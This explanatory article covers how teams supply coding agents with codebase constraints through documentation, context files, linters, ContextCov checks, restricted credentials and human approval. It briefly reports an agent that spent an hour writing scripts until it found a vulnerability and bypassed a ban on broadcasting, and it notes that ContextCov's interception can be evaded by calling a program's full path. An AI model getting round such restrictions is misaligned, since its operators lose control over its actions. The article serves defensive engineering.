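Automatic checks tested whether the documents were up to date, correctly structured and linked to each other. Another agent regularly searched for text that no longer matched the code and opened pull requests to correct it. Deciding whether a paragraph still describes the program correctly takes judgement, unlike checking for a broken link, so this agent could make mistakes too.

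An index is useful only if agents follow its links. *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* cites a trial in which agents that received no reminder opened a separate policy file in 12 of 347 runs, or about 3%. OpenAI's agents at least had an index in every session that showed them where to look, but Lopopolo does not report how often they opened the right document.

Besides using documents, the team divided each part of the product into layers and allowed code to depend on other layers only in a fixed order. Custom linters, programs that inspect code for forbidden patterns, rejected code that broke this order. Their error messages included instructions for fixing the problem, so an agent got the relevant guidance when it broke the rule.

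Even so, the agents copied poor patterns from each other's code. At first, the engineers spent every Friday cleaning up, but this became impractical as the code grew. They then wrote down a set of principles and had Codex regularly search for violations and propose fixes. When a written rule did not work well enough, they turned it into an automatic check.

The experiment is good evidence that a team can make a new codebase much easier for agents to work in. But the team had no history to recover, because it was present for every decision and could have the agents record each one at the time. A company with a 15-year-old system would have to find out why departed colleagues wrote certain lines and which customers depend on them before it could do the same.

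The project also had no comparison team, and OpenAI sells Codex. Lopopolo warns against assuming that other projects would get the same results without a similar investment, and does not know how well the architecture will stay coherent over several years.

### Recovering undocumented knowledge at Meta

Meta (2026) described an attempt to recover such knowledge from an existing data-processing pipeline with more than 4,100 files in three programming languages. Adding a single data field could require coordinated changes in six subsystems. Agents often produced code that compiled but was subtly wrong.

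Meta used more than 50 specialised agents to study the pipeline. Eleven of them read every file and answered five questions about each module:

1. What does it configure?
2. How do people usually modify it?
3. Which non-obvious patterns cause builds to fail?
4. Which other modules does it depend on?
5. What undocumented knowledge is buried in the code comments?

Other agents turned the answers into context files, then criticised and corrected the files. The 59 resulting files, each 25 to 35 lines long, cover all of the code modules, up from about 5%. They list commands, the most important files to open, links, and more than 50 non-obvious patterns. One pattern concerned values that the code marked as "deprecated" but that nobody could remove because the format of stored or transmitted data depended on them. In another, two settings used different names for the same field, and confusing them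 produced wrong output without an error message.

Each file is about 1,000 tokens long, and an agent loads it only when it is relevant. In preliminary tests on six tasks, agents with the files used about 40% fewer tool calls and tokens. Meta also reports that complex work now takes about 30 minutes, down from about two days of research and discussions with engineers. It does not report how often agents broke constraints before and after the files were added, which would be a better measure for the question here.

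Meta says that nobody had written these patterns down before, but its agents found them by reading code and comments. The question about comments revealed the most. The knowledge was therefore scattered and hard to find, but there were traces of it in the code and comments. This method would not find a sales manager's promise that had never affected the code.

Meta argues that context files did badly in academic research because models already knew the famous projects from training. That could explain the SWE-bench results in the ETH trial, but model-written files did no better on the less familiar projects. Meta's files also went through several rounds of criticism, whereas the ETH trial's model-written files came from the agents' standard commands. A fair test of Meta's explanation would compare both kinds of file on the same private codebase.

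### Custom linters

A team can enforce some rules with automated checks instead of relying on the agent to follow them. For example, a custom linter could reject `distinct()` in the function that builds Django's drop-down menus. This would work even if the agent's context didn't mention PostgreSQL's point columns, although an error message that mentioned them could help the agent choose a better fix. The check would have to be limited to that function, because other parts of Django use `distinct()` legitimately.

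*Cheap Code, Costly Judgment* (Davis, Amusuo and colleagues, 2026) describes how a software engineering professor on the research team used Claude over 12 weeks to build a system that makes teaching documents accessible to people with disabilities. The professor read almost none of the code. By the end, the project had accumulated 577 custom checks of its own code, in addition to standard ones. The tests, checks, tools and documents came to 1.16 million lines, about 2.75 times the size of the product.

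One of the professor's tools both told agents about constraints and enforced them. Agents kept making plausible changes that broke rules they had not seen, and then wasted time repairing those changes. The professor built software that looked up the constraints on the files a task was likely to change, and added only those to the agent's instructions. This avoids the main problem with a single large context file. But the study followed one developer and had no comparison group, so it cannot show how much any of these measures helped.

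### Turning instructions into checks with ContextCov

Writing hundreds of checks by hand would take a long time, so *ContextCov* (Sharma, 2026) generates them from a context file. It first splits the file into individual instructions and records the headings above each one. If "Use pytest" appears under "Backend" and "Testing", a language model rewrites it as a complete rule about testing the backend. ContextCov then selects a way to enforce the rule.

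| Kind of rule | Example | How ContextCov checks it |
|---|---|---|
| Commands | Never run `npm run compile` | A small program intercepts the command before it runs |
| Code style | Avoid unnecessary brackets in certain functions | A program analyses the structure of the code |
| Architecture | One part of the program must not import another | A program maps the imports and looks for forbidden links |
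| Design that needs interpretation | Do not use another component's stored settings | A language model reviews the change and gives a warning |

ContextCov intercepts commands by putting its own program where the computer will find it before the real one. If a command breaks a rule, ContextCov blocks it and gives the agent an explanation. Otherwise, it passes the command to the real program. An agent could get around this by specifying the real program's exact location, but Sharma designed the system to catch mistakes by well-intentioned agents, not attacks.

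Sharma tested ContextCov on 300 SWE-bench tasks with an agent running on GPT-5.2. The agent always had the project's rules in a context file. In one condition it received no further help, in another Claude Opus 4.5 reviewed its patches against the rules, and in the third ContextCov's checks reported violations. The agent could revise its work up to five times in response to either kind of feedback.

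| Condition | Final patches with no detected violation | Passed the functional tests |
|---|---|---|
| Context file only | 67.0% | 53.0% |
| Context file and review by a model | 50.3% | 52.3% |
| Context file and ContextCov | 88.3% | 57.3% |

ContextCov reduced the share of patches with a rule violation from 33.0% to 11.7%. The agent had the rules in both conditions, so the checks mostly corrected failures to apply them, which more explanation might not have fixed. The agent also solved slightly more tasks, so the checks do not seem to have made it worse at writing working code. Average running time rose from about 328 seconds to 422.

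The compliance figure warrants some caution because it comes from ContextCov's own checks, which the agent had several chances to satisfy before the final measurement. Human reviewers agreed with 82.8% of a sample of 384 violations that the checks had found in existing code, so about one in six was a false alarm. An agent that acts on a false alarm may change correct code.

The result for review by a model is harder to interpret. The 50.3% is identical to the share of patches that the reviewing model approved, and the average number of violations is identical too, so the figure may reflect that model's assessments instead of ContextCov's checks. The comparison between ContextCov and the context file alone is more useful.

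The rules may also have been unusually easy to enforce. The projects had no context files, so a model wrote some from contribution guides, linter settings and existing automatic checks. Rules written by developers may be vaguer. ContextCov interprets vague rules strictly. Given an instruction to use the package manager pnpm, it blocks three alternatives throughout the project, even if the developer meant the rule for one folder.

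### Restricted credentials and human approval

When an agent's actions could destroy data, limiting what it can do is safer than trying to recognise every bad command. In Khatri's experiment, Khatri removed the agents' GitHub credentials, blocked the commands for saving and publishing changes, and cut the machines off from GitHub. An agent that found another way to run a blocked command would still have had no GitHub credentials or connection.

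A login that lets an agent read a live database but not change it protects every table, including those nobody has told the agent are important. The restriction has to apply to the credential itself. At PocketOS, the founder had created a token for managing web domains, but it could also delete storage. A restriction is weaker if the agent can find a way around it. An interviewee in *How Do Practitioners Build SE Agents?* described an agent that was not allowed to broadcast messages but spent nearly an hour writing scripts until it found a vulnerability and bypassed the restriction.

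When a task requires an agent to have write access to live data, a person can approve each dangerous step. This is practical only if there are few such steps. Anthropic estimates that 0.8% of agents' tool calls are irreversible, so a task with 250 calls would contain two on average. A developer can consider two requests carefully, but would probably stop reading them after dozens.

The request for approval also has to go to the owner of the affected system, because the developer who started the agent may know no more than the agent about another team's database. Many code-hosting services let teams require approval from the owner of certain files, and a company can apply the same principle to live systems. The request should identify what the action will affect. "Delete the volume that holds customers' bookings?" would be much easier to judge than a command with a long identification number.

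Different constraints therefore call for different combinations of telling and enforcement:

| Constraint | What to tell the agent | What to enforce |
|---|---|---|
| Errors go to the code that called a method | The convention and an example | A linter rejects code that handles them on the spot |
| The billing team decides how invoices work | Who owns the files | The billing team must approve changes to them |
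| An old interface must work until December | The promise and its end date | A test fails if someone removes the interface early |
| No agent may delete live data | Which systems are live | The agent's credential cannot delete anything there |
| A rejected design may be acceptable in a new situation | Why the team rejected it | Nothing automatic; an experienced reviewer has to decide |

Naur's doubts about documentation matter most for the last row, because a record of an old decision does not settle whether the same reasons apply to a new case.

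### What practitioners consider effective

People who build software engineering agents favour both approaches. *How Do Practitioners Build SE Agents?* reports a survey in which respondents rated practices that had come up in the study's interviews.

| Practice | Respondents who rated it effective |
|---|---|
| Turn recurring knowledge into reusable skills | 83.8% |
| Have the agent ask a person when knowledge is missing | 83.5% |
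| Enforce high-risk constraints outside the prompt | 80.8% |
| Provide context gradually, as the task requires it | 73.1% |

The third practice includes intercepting tool calls, giving agents as little access as possible, isolating them from other systems and requiring human authorisation. With about 80 respondents, each percentage has a margin of error of roughly 8 to 10 points, so the order of the first three means little. The ratings are also opinions about what works, and the study did not compare teams that used these practices with teams that did not.

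### Noticing the constraint

Somebody has to notice a constraint before they can write a specific rule for it. Sharma distinguishes between instructions that are missing or too vague and clear instructions that an agent breaks, and designed ContextCov only for clear instructions that an agent breaks. If nobody has written down that old invoices must be kept when a customer's account is deleted, ContextCov has no instruction to turn into a check.

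People often notice a constraint because an agent has just broken it. In the project Davis and colleagues studied, the professor repeatedly saw agents fail in the same way and then added a check or changed the design to prevent it. OpenAI's team likewise turned review comments and bugs into documents and linters. Ghimire and Damian cite a survey in which developers said they mainly changed their rules for agents to correct the AI's mistakes.

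Adding a rule after the first mistake is reasonable if the mistake takes ten minutes to repair, but too late if it destroys the only copy of a database. Broad restrictions help in such cases because nobody has to foresee the exact mistake. For instance, a company could require a product manager's approval before anyone removes a public interface. That could save the interface in the earlier example even if neither the agent nor the developers had heard of the sales manager's promise, as long as the product manager knew about it or asked the sales team.

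Somebody still has to realise that a category of action is risky. The team with the shared test server, for example, might not think to limit the number of runs until an agent had overloaded it.
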